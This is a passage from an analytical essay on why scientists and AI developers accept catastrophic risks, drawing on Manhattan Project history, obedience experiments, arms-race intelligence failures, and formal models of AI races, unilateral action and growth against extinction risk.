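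Hill and Stein then compared structures that looked likely to attract many citations with ones that didn't. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among federally funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and who cared less about publishing first, which suggests that the difficulty of working on important proteins is not the only reason for the lower quality. In a survey experiment that included researchers from several fields, those who believed a project was very competitive also worked faster and planned fewer quality checks.

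Hill and Stein's research is better evidence than most recollections of famous scientists, because they could measure the quality of finished work. It also shows that people will rush without a heroic story, since racing to solve a protein's shape is not a mission to save humanity. Money is harder to rule out as a motive because academics can turn credit into salary, as Kellogg Insight (2025) pointed out in an article on this research. At an AI company, being first also brings customers, so the desire for credit is even harder to separate from the desire for profit.

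Later teams recovered most of the quality the racing biologists had sacrificed, but repeating the experiments cost billions of dollars. A field can tolerate a lot of hurried work if somebody can redo it, but the same haste would be far more dangerous in a project whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

### Daring at Los Alamos

Scientists can also win admiration by taking physical risks. At Los Alamos, some physicists measured how close a piece of plutonium was to a runaway chain reaction by placing material around it by hand. The material reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, which sped up the reaction. Richard Feynman compared this to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon.

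On 21 August 1945, after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was doing such an experiment at night. He dropped a heavy metal brick onto the assembly, and the reaction surged. He pulled the pile apart but died of radiation sickness 25 days later, aged 24. Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin used the same plutonium core to demonstrate the technique to colleagues. He lowered half of a beryllium shell over it and kept a gap open with a screwdriver. When the screwdriver slipped, Slotin knocked the shell away, but he also died of radiation sickness nine days later.

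Slotin had done the demonstration many times, sometimes in jeans and cowboy boots. Fermi reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing it. After the accident, officials praised him for saving the others in the room. His quick reaction had limited their exposure, but he had also created the danger. The seven other people in the room included a security guard who, like the guard sitting near Daghlian in the earlier accident, had not come to Los Alamos to do dangerous physics.

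Alvin Graves, who stood closest to Slotin and became seriously ill, later became the scientific director of Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. He and the military commander went ahead although the winds had become less favourable. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The fallout was much worse than it would otherwise have been because the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, its designers having misunderstood how part of its fuel would behave. The harm is therefore weak evidence that surviving one accident had made Graves careless about other people's exposure.

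Research on risk-taking gives little reason to expect physical courage to carry over to decisions about strangers. In 2002 the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz found that people who took risks in one area of life, such as sport, were often cautious in another, such as money. In a 2020 review of experiments, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people took slightly more risk when choosing for others than for themselves, but the average difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Most of the choices had small or imaginary stakes. An admired risk-taker could still influence an organisation by making cautious colleagues look timid, but neither line of research measured this.

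After Slotin's death, Los Alamos continued its weapons work but stopped the daring practice of assembling critical cores by hand. Operators instead used remote controls from about a quarter of a mile away.

### After Germany surrendered

Germany's surrender in May 1945 tested the scientists' loyalty to their cause, since the bomb project had begun in response to the German threat. Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war and joined because he feared a Nazi victory. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he would like to think he would have stopped to take stock and left. He could not understand why he had not, except that leaving "simply was not in the air". He compared himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed to do one thing.

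Wilson knew of nobody who had left at that point. Joseph Rotblat, who later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying, had left several months earlier. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother and also a physicist, remembered the spring of 1945 much as Wilson did. He said most of the fervour for the bomb had been anti-fascist, but when Germany surrendered "nobody slowed up one little bit". Robert Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the pace had actually increased.

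The three men explained the same fact differently. Robert Oppenheimer said that the laboratory wanted the bomb ready in case the war against Japan required it. Frank Oppenheimer denied that the war with Japan was the reason and blamed the machinery, which had "caught us in its trap" and left everyone anxious to see it work. He seems to be describing curiosity, or the wish to finish a job, more than loyalty to a cause. But Japan was still fighting, and many of the staff had friends or relatives in the Pacific. Wilson and Frank were also speaking decades later, after years of regret about nuclear weapons, and may have remembered themselves as less thoughtful than they were.

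Wilson had in fact stopped to think during the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described calling a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer warned Wilson that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. Wilson recalled about 20 people attending, though in the film he put it at between 30 and 50. He dated the meeting to between January and April 1945, when Germany's defeat already looked certain.

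The people at the meeting asked why they were still making a bomb. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If the bomb stayed secret, they would design the peace without knowing about the most important weapon in the world. The scientists also suspected that the army would keep it secret unless someone demonstrated it. They agreed to go back to work and finish it as fast as they could.

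This was a serious argument, and Wilson found it persuasive at the time, though by 1982 he was calling it a "rationalization". It turned an objection to the work into a reason to hurry. It also came with a deadline, because delegates to the San Francisco conference signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the Trinity test. If the conference had really kept the scientists at work, some of them should have reconsidered at the end of June, but Wilson did not describe anyone doing so. The argument seems to have reassured people who were already inclined to continue.

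### Confidence from weapons tests

The war can explain the Los Alamos scientists' urgency. In the 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began studying people who designed nuclear weapons in peacetime, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to MIT News, he found that they did not fear the weapons they made. Three-quarters were active Christians, and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, so he could not explain their calm by assuming the laboratory hired only war enthusiasts.

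Gusterson's explanation centred on nuclear tests. A scientist predicts how a new device will behave, works through a long series of technical obstacles, and waits anxiously for the explosion. When the prediction comes true, the scientist feels in control of the weapon. Gusterson compared tests to rites of passage, the ceremonies that turn a young person into a full member of a community. A review of his book *Nuclear Rites* in MIT Technology Review described how this sense of control carried over to the political and military setting in which governments might use the bombs. In an interview published by Guernica, Gusterson said that most of the scientists were quite sure nobody would ever use them.

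A successful test is good evidence that a designer understands the device, but it shows almost nothing about whether a president will stay calm in a crisis. If Gusterson is right, the scientists let the confidence they had earned in their devices make them more confident about how leaders would behave. But people who were terrified of nuclear weapons would rarely have applied to Livermore, so some of the scientists' calm probably predated any test. They could also point out that nuclear deterrence had prevented a war between the superpowers so far. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described their certainty as a form of denial. That diagnosis is hard to check, because a scientist with good reasons for confidence would give much the same answers as one in denial.

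The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Gusterson found that weapons scientists felt thrown away, and one put up a sign offering to work for food. Some of their anxiety eased when the government agreed to buy them expensive equipment for simulating explosions. The equipment clearly appealed to them partly because it meant job security, but also because it let them go on doing difficult physics. To the extent that curiosity drove them, they could satisfy it by working on a safer problem.

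### Experiments on harm in the name of science

Historical cases cannot show what people would have done without the cause, but experiments can vary the cause, though only in much smaller ways. In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that he was studying how punishment affects learning. They had to give a man in another room an electric shock for each mistake he made, raising the voltage every time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one standard version, 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. Milgram thought they had handed responsibility to the experimenter and were simply obeying.

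The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher proposed a different explanation, called engaged followership. On this view, people follow instructions to do harm because they identify with the cause, not because they obey blindly. As evidence, they point to how participants responded to the experimenter's set replies when they hesitated, which began with a polite request to continue and ended with a direct order. In Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009, everyone who received the final order, "You have no other choice", refused to go on. An appeal to the needs of the experiment worked much better.

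Milgram ran many versions of his experiment, and the share of participants who continued to the end varied greatly between them. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague asked psychologists and students to judge how far each version would lead participants to identify with the experimenter or with the victim. Participants were more likely to continue to the end in versions judged to encourage identification with the experimenter, with a correlation of about 0.75. But the judges were guessing, half a century later, how other people had felt. In a later online study, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney asked people to choose insulting words for increasingly pleasant groups. Participants were more likely to continue after an appeal to science than after an order. This is a cleaner test, but choosing insulting words is much less extreme than apparently electrocuting someone.

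Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz challenged this explanation in 2017 with recordings of 91 interviews that Milgram's team had held right after the sessions. Of the participants who had obeyed, 72% said at least once that the man was not really being harmed. This was their most common justification, and they did not usually appeal to science. Perhaps they trusted Yale not to let anyone get hurt. If so, they thought the danger was low, and the cause had not made them accept more of it. Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who believed the shocks were painful were less likely to obey.

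Laurent Bègue and Kevin Vezirian tested engaged followership with an animal as the victim. Their participants believed they were helping research into a treatment for Alzheimer's disease by giving repeated doses of a toxic chemical to a large fish, which was actually a realistic robot. The researchers had some participants think favourably about science beforehand, and these people went further with the doses. The experiment differs from most evidence on this subject because the researchers changed people's attitude to the cause and then observed what they did.

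Asking people to think well of science just before a scientist asks them to do something may hint at what the scientist wants. The favourable mood could also have made the procedure seem less harmful through the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a technology's risks by how one feels about it. Many people who would never risk a human life accept animal deaths in medical research, which is legal and regulated. The study shows that respect for science can increase willingness to do a familiar kind of harm, but not that it would lead anyone to put a city at risk.

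AI researchers differ from the participants in all these studies, in some ways that could make them less likely to go along with harm and others that could make them more likely. Milgram's volunteers knew little about research on learning and had less than an hour to decide, with an expert standing nearby. An AI researcher may know as much as the manager giving the instructions and can spend months consulting colleagues, so simple deference is less likely. But the researcher may also have devoted a career to the mission, and so could identify with the cause much more strongly than a volunteer who had only answered an advertisement. The harm is also more remote, because an AI researcher contributes a small part to a system that might cause a disaster years later, whereas Milgram's participants heard screams. The experiments make it plausible that a scientific cause helps people to justify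 harm, but they cannot show how large the effect is among professionals.

### Zookeepers with a calling

Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson studied American zookeepers who had built their lives around a cause. Zookeepers often have degrees but earn little for dirty work. The researchers interviewed some, then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos. Many felt they had a calling, meaning that their talents had destined them to look after animals. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and were more willing to give up pay, comfort and free time for it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, which would make leaving feel like abandoning the animals.

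But the keepers with a stronger calling also held their zoo to a higher standard. They expected managers to treat animal care as a moral duty too, and could be suspicious of those who seemed to put business first. This does not fit well with the simple idea that a sense of mission makes employees go along with whatever their organisation does. People who take a cause seriously enough to make great personal sacrifices for it may also judge their employer by it.

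The survey relied on the keepers' own answers at one point in time. People who had already given up a lot for the job may have come to see it as a calling to justify the sacrifice. The survey also measured what keepers would sacrifice themselves, not their willingness to endanger visitors. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so few of them have to show their devotion by accepting low wages.

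The zookeepers' higher standards resemble the behaviour of some AI employees, such as those who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing development. Employees can be loyal to a mission without being loyal to the company that claims to serve it. A company that recruits people for a cause may find them harder to manage if they think it has betrayed that cause, unless it can persuade them that leaving the work to others would be worse.

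## The argument that someone worse will build it first

Someone who fears a technology may still work on it if leaving would put it in careless hands. This "someone worse" argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology whatever we do.
2. The others are less careful than we are.
3. Whoever builds it first will largely control what happens next.
4. Our joining the race will not speed it up much.

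If all four are true, responsible people should try to build it first, even if they wish nobody could. They can reach this conclusion without underestimating the danger, because they are comparing it with a worse danger rather than with safety.

Suppose a rival's project has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and ours would have a 10% chance. If we join and are equally likely to win, the overall chance falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both teams hurry and raises their risks by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall chance is 22.5%, so we should stay out. If the rival had only a 70% chance of ever finishing without us, the risk of staying out would be 14%, and joining at 15% would be a mistake even if neither team hurried.

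The premises about inevitability, control and speed are mainly matters of fact, although a heroic frontier narrative can make people surer of them than the evidence justifies. The narrative contributes more directly to the belief that others are less careful, because it presents the builders as exceptional people acting for humanity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds this belief in the public reasoning of three AI leaders. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman presented American-led AGI as the alternative to an authoritarian version. Altman and Amodei could both be right, since Altman was comparing America with dictatorships, but Musk and Amodei cannot both run the most careful company. Outsiders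 could check some of these claims by comparing the companies' safety practices, and would be better judges than the companies.

### Inevitability as a reason

Tallarita lists inevitability first among the bomb builders' reasons, and points out that believing in it makes the question of whether to build something seem pointless. In the spring of 1941, James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, came to believe that a nuclear bomb was inevitable, because other countries would soon have the same ideas and one of them would act. He began taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he said he did not think he had missed a night since. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

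Chadwick was right that others would think of a bomb, since the basic physics was public. Germany had the idea but never made a serious attempt to build one. The United States was the only country to succeed during the war. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project.

Delaying a technology can make it safer even if it is certain to arrive. In Tan's model of an AI race, the chance that a system is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before release and λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.2 a year, a delay that extends this research from five years to ten would cut the risk of disaster from 37% to 14%. The benefit would be smaller if researchers needed the most advanced models to learn much about safety, as many at AI companies believe.

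*Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, considers a cynical version of the argument, in which people assume that someone else will build it, so they might as well get rich before they die. It grants this "a grain of truth" but warns that such explanations often oversimplify human psychology. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and are responsible for how they use it. The project's origins support this, because physicists had to persuade governments that a bomb was worth pursuing.

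Another reason, according to Tallarita, is that people can understand a danger without quite believing in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy inside atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not expect it to happen. Tallarita admits to a similar reaction to superintelligence, having worried about it since 2015 without changing any important life choices. People who react this way may find the "someone worse" argument easy to accept, because the rival's success feels like a real threat to them while the catastrophe feels theoretical.

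### The German bomb

Two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham used an early form of the argument in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). They told the British government that a uranium bomb would be practically irresistible, and that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls recommended that Britain start work on an atomic bomb, even though they had no information that anyone else had thought of it and considered it quite possible that nobody in Germany had. But German scientists could read the same published physics, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing one. No shelter would protect against it, so the best defence was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. Preparing the uranium would take months at best,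 and by the time Britain learned of a German bomb it would be too late to start.

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum is more careful than most later versions of the argument. Frisch and Peierls claimed only that a German bomb was possible, and even a small chance of Hitler having one was a strong reason to prepare. They wanted Britain to have a bomb as a deterrent, which did not require using it. They also suggested ways to find out what Germany was doing, such as watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and tracing the chemist Klaus Clusius, who had invented the best method of separating uranium isotopes.

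Frisch and Peierls made the bomb look much easier to build than it was. They thought about a pound of separated uranium would be enough, but the Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds. The same mistake would have made a German bomb look much closer.

In June 1942 German leaders decided against a crash programme. Their experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the workers and materials. German scientists continued their research, according to the Nuclear Museum, but nobody organised it on an industrial scale. The Manhattan Project grew mostly after Germany, its only feared competitor, had dropped out.

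The Allies had good reasons to keep worrying. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. According to HistoryNet, the Germans were known to have begun uranium research two years before the Americans, and after Allied attacks they quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an important ingredient for a reactor. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, later said in an interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum that the project "was built on fear".

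General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent an intelligence team called the Alsos Mission into Europe to investigate. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and lagged far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as later calling this evidence "irrefutable" and noting that it came eight months before the first American test. In a history thesis at Columbia University, Preston (2017) writes that the Allies became certain later, shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. The dates may differ because papers from one university could not rule out secret work elsewhere.

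On either date, the Allies knew this before they had a bomb to test. On 23 April 1945, Groves wrote that the bomb's purpose was to win the war more quickly, with fewer American deaths, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). According to *always the target*, an article from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, everyone connected with the project knew by then that Germany would not be the target. Fear of Germany is therefore a much better explanation for why the project began than for why it continued.

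The scientists had also overestimated how much control they would gain by being first. Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a deterrent, but the US government got control of it and used it to destroy two cities. Leo Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached President Truman. The head of an AI company has much more control over its product than the physicists had over the bomb, but most of the company's researchers do not.

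The Manhattan Project probably also led to nuclear weapons sooner, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the expense. Secrets stolen from the project then helped the Soviet Union catch up. Nobody can say how many years sooner either country got the bomb as a result, but physicists who joined to stop Hitler also helped start the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

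### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to retaliate.

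Daniel Ellsberg worked on this problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he described working 70-hour weeks among colleagues who believed they were literally saving the world. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. When a former adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg replied that he would gladly work without pay.

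In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg concluded that he and his colleagues had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem", and had made the world less safe by helping to speed up an arms race. Officials classified the new estimate above top secret, and the American missile programme did not slow down.

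Ellsberg describes analysts who had a sense of mission and mistakenly believed they were in a race, but his account does not show that one caused the other. Anyone who trusted the secret estimates had reason to be alarmed, with or without a sense of mission. The mission's larger effect may have been to make analysts less likely to question the estimates. Ellsberg wrote that his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the president, and people who believe that will not expect outsiders to correct them. The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, though they also had an interest in limiting the Air Force's budget.

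### Races that were real

American experts have also underestimated their rivals. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton writes that the consensus put the earliest probable date of a Soviet atomic bomb at 1953, almost four years too late. Unlike the missile gap, the space race was real. The Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in April 1961 and secretly worked on landing cosmonauts on the Moon, though its officials later denied having competed.

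The rival country can act on the same argument, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for this reason they secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon's decision shows that a country can stop when its rival may not, though this does not necessarily persuade the rival to stop too.

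There is much less doubt that AI companies are racing than there was about Germany in 1943, because the companies release their models and anyone can compare them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which helped sustain the false belief in a missile gap.

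It is harder to know how fast rivals would go if they were not chasing each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. The history of the companies supports the first point. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google in 2015, and former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Both groups had reasons to distrust the leading company at the time, and both created a competitor that the others had to keep up with.

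### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose s = 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

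A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and then no team wants to change its precautions. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

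The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row, five teams are more dangerous than two at the same enmity, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Information also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts them to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk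 from 3% to about 1.3%, since the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that cut precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down, that there is a single winner, and that every team calculates its interests correctly. In their model, teams also cannot decline to race, and no government can stop them. Real companies release many AI models, and some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model shows that careful people can take terrible risks even without a heroic story.

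Such a story could still make matters worse by raising enmity. A team that thinks only it can be trusted with AGI will see less value in a rival's safe success. Nationalism and the desire for profit could have the same effect. The model also weakens the premise that others are less careful. In it, teams choose how careful to be based on the competition, so a responsible team may have to become less responsible to win.

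There is some experimental support for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a simplified race based their choices on what their opponent had done and on who was ahead. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants could not hurt anyone, but competition was enough to change their behaviour without a historic mission.

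### How fear of disaster can speed a race

Tan built a model in which even a terrible danger does not make everyone stop. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, the winner gives up 10 to release it, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. The leader's expected result is 90 − 100 − 10, a loss of 20. The follower faces the same risk with no prize, so it expects to lose 100. Leading is better by 80, even though both sides would be better off if nobody released anything.

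If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000 instead, both sides would expect to lose far more, but leading would still be better by exactly 80 because the danger falls equally on both.

Now suppose the leader thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 80% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the advantage of leading rises from 80 to 180. If the loss would be 10,000, the advantage rises to 1,080. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two chances of being safe. The people most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they believe their rivals are more careless.

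This could explain why Amodei warns so seriously about AI while building it, without assuming hidden greed or disbelief. But the calculation compares only leading with following and leaves out the option of nobody going ahead. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint can last if both sides fear the catastrophe more than they value being first. He replies that their model describes the decision before a race starts, whereas in his the rival is already accelerating. The dispute is therefore about whether it is too late for an agreement, which cannot be settled mathematically.

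The incentive to race also depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the loser kept 45% of the prize in the original example, following would be slightly better than leading and the incentive would disappear. So far, being first with a new AI model has given companies a lead of a few months. People who expect AGI to be different think it will improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch up. This may be true, but it is a prediction about a technology that does not yet exist, and a company that wants to justify racing has a reason to believe it.

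### One optimist is enough

People who all want the best for humanity can still go ahead with bad projects too often if any of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If five companies independently consider a project that is in fact a bad idea, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). With ten companies, it is about 89%. This can happen even though no individual company is biased, because the project goes ahead if only the most optimistic company favors it.

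Real companies do not judge independently, because they hire from the same universities and from each other, and they read much of the same research. If they always reached the same verdict, the chance of anyone going ahead would fall to 20%, but whenever one company was wrong, all five would be. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates cases between these extremes, using AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. With 14 independent advisers, the chance that all are wrong is about one in 20 million. When their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 1.5%.

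The same method gives a 49% chance that at least one of the five companies goes ahead. The chance that all five do rises from 0.03% to about 2%. Shared beliefs therefore reduce the chance of a lone reckless company, but also the chance that anyone will object when the whole industry is mistaken. A heroic story popular across the industry could have this effect even without making anyone more optimistic on average.

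Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project's value does not depend on who carries it out. People who make the "someone worse" argument believe that it does, so one company's mistake can lead to a race. Once the most optimistic company has started, more cautious ones may decide they should join to stop it from winning. All five companies can then end up building something that four of them thought nobody should build.

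One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each judge makes sizeable random errors. If any of four judges could act alone, each should wait until the project looks better than break-even by one standard deviation of their error. They could also hold a vote and accept the result, so that the middle judgement decides instead of the most optimistic one.

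*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that scientists were once too deferential but now win prizes for originality. A stronger reply for AI is that society can usually survive a maverick's mistake and learn from it, which would be impossible if the mistake caused human extinction.

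### Who joins and who stays

The same logic applies to who becomes an AI researcher. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and never learned how. A vote limited to people able to carry out the project would leave them out.

Suppose that half of 1,000 talented graduates think advanced AI is too dangerous to build. If 10% of the worried graduates join the field and 50% of the others do, the field gets 50 worried researchers and 250 unworried ones, so only 17% of its members are worried, compared with half of the original group. If 20% of the worried researchers then leave each year and only 5% of the others do, the worried share falls to about 11% after three years. Nobody has changed their mind or discounted a warning, but a newcomer would find that most experts in the field seem to agree that the work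 is acceptable.

The "someone worse" argument can partly reverse this selection by giving worried people a reason to join. A company known for caution may attract many of them, which would help explain why so many Anthropic employees speak openly about extinction. But the argument appeals only to people who think their employer is safer than its rivals and that their own work makes a difference, so many employees of such a company can be optimistic about it even though they are pessimistic about AI.

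People who lose this optimism tend to leave. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Philbrick (2026), and resigned in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Each such resignation increases the share of remaining staff who believe their company is the careful one.

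## How promised benefits change the risk people accept

People who fear a careless rival can justify dangerous work even if they expect little good to come of it. Many AI developers also expect enormous good. That expectation may give them a sound reason to accept more danger, or it may make the same danger look smaller to them. A patient with a failing heart might sensibly accept an operation that kills 5% of patients, but if hope for a cure leads them to guess that it kills only 2%, they have made a mistake.

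AI developers who hope to end disease could be reasoning like either of the two heart patients. To tell which, it helps to know how much risk the benefits would justify for someone who judged the danger correctly.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out how promised benefits change the risk people accept. He imagined a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year the AI raises everyone's income by 10%, compared with the usual 2% or so in the United States, but it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

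Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, around six times what the average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and gains 10%, so society should continue. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the 10% gain.

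How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If each doubling improves life by only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. With an annual risk of 2% instead of 1%, society should never start in either case. Jones calls both annual risk figures "completely made up".

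In the more cautious case, anyone who already consumes 57% more than the average American should refuse the gamble from the start. Many AI researchers earn far more than that, so if they accept more risk than the public does, the prospect of higher incomes for everyone probably isn't the reason.

Jones also considered a single decision in which society either adopts AI and faces an immediate chance of extinction, or never adopts it. The table shows the highest chance of extinction society should accept. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

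| How much each doubling of income improves life | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The middle row shows how the calculation works. A year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption relative to today's American average. An average year is now worth 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Jones adds up all future years, giving less weight to later ones. Without AI the total is 325, which includes the gains from ordinary growth. Growth of 10% raises the total to 341.7, which justifies a risk of 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite income would raise the total only to 350. Fast growth and longer lives together raise it to 458,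 which justifies a risk of 29%.

By the same formula, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%. A promise of boundless wealth should therefore barely raise the risk a careful person accepts, unless extra income stays unusually valuable as people get richer, but a promise of much longer life should raise it a lot. So a high tolerance for risk does not by itself show that someone has been carried away by a heroic story.

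The 29% figure applies only if society must choose between AI now and no AI ever, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. On his numbers, adopting AI ten years later would lower the total from 458 to about 431, a loss of about 6%. If researchers could remove the danger in those ten years, society should wait whenever the present risk is above 6%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was sometimes the best choice.

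### Superintelligence as surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom also models the best time to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually.

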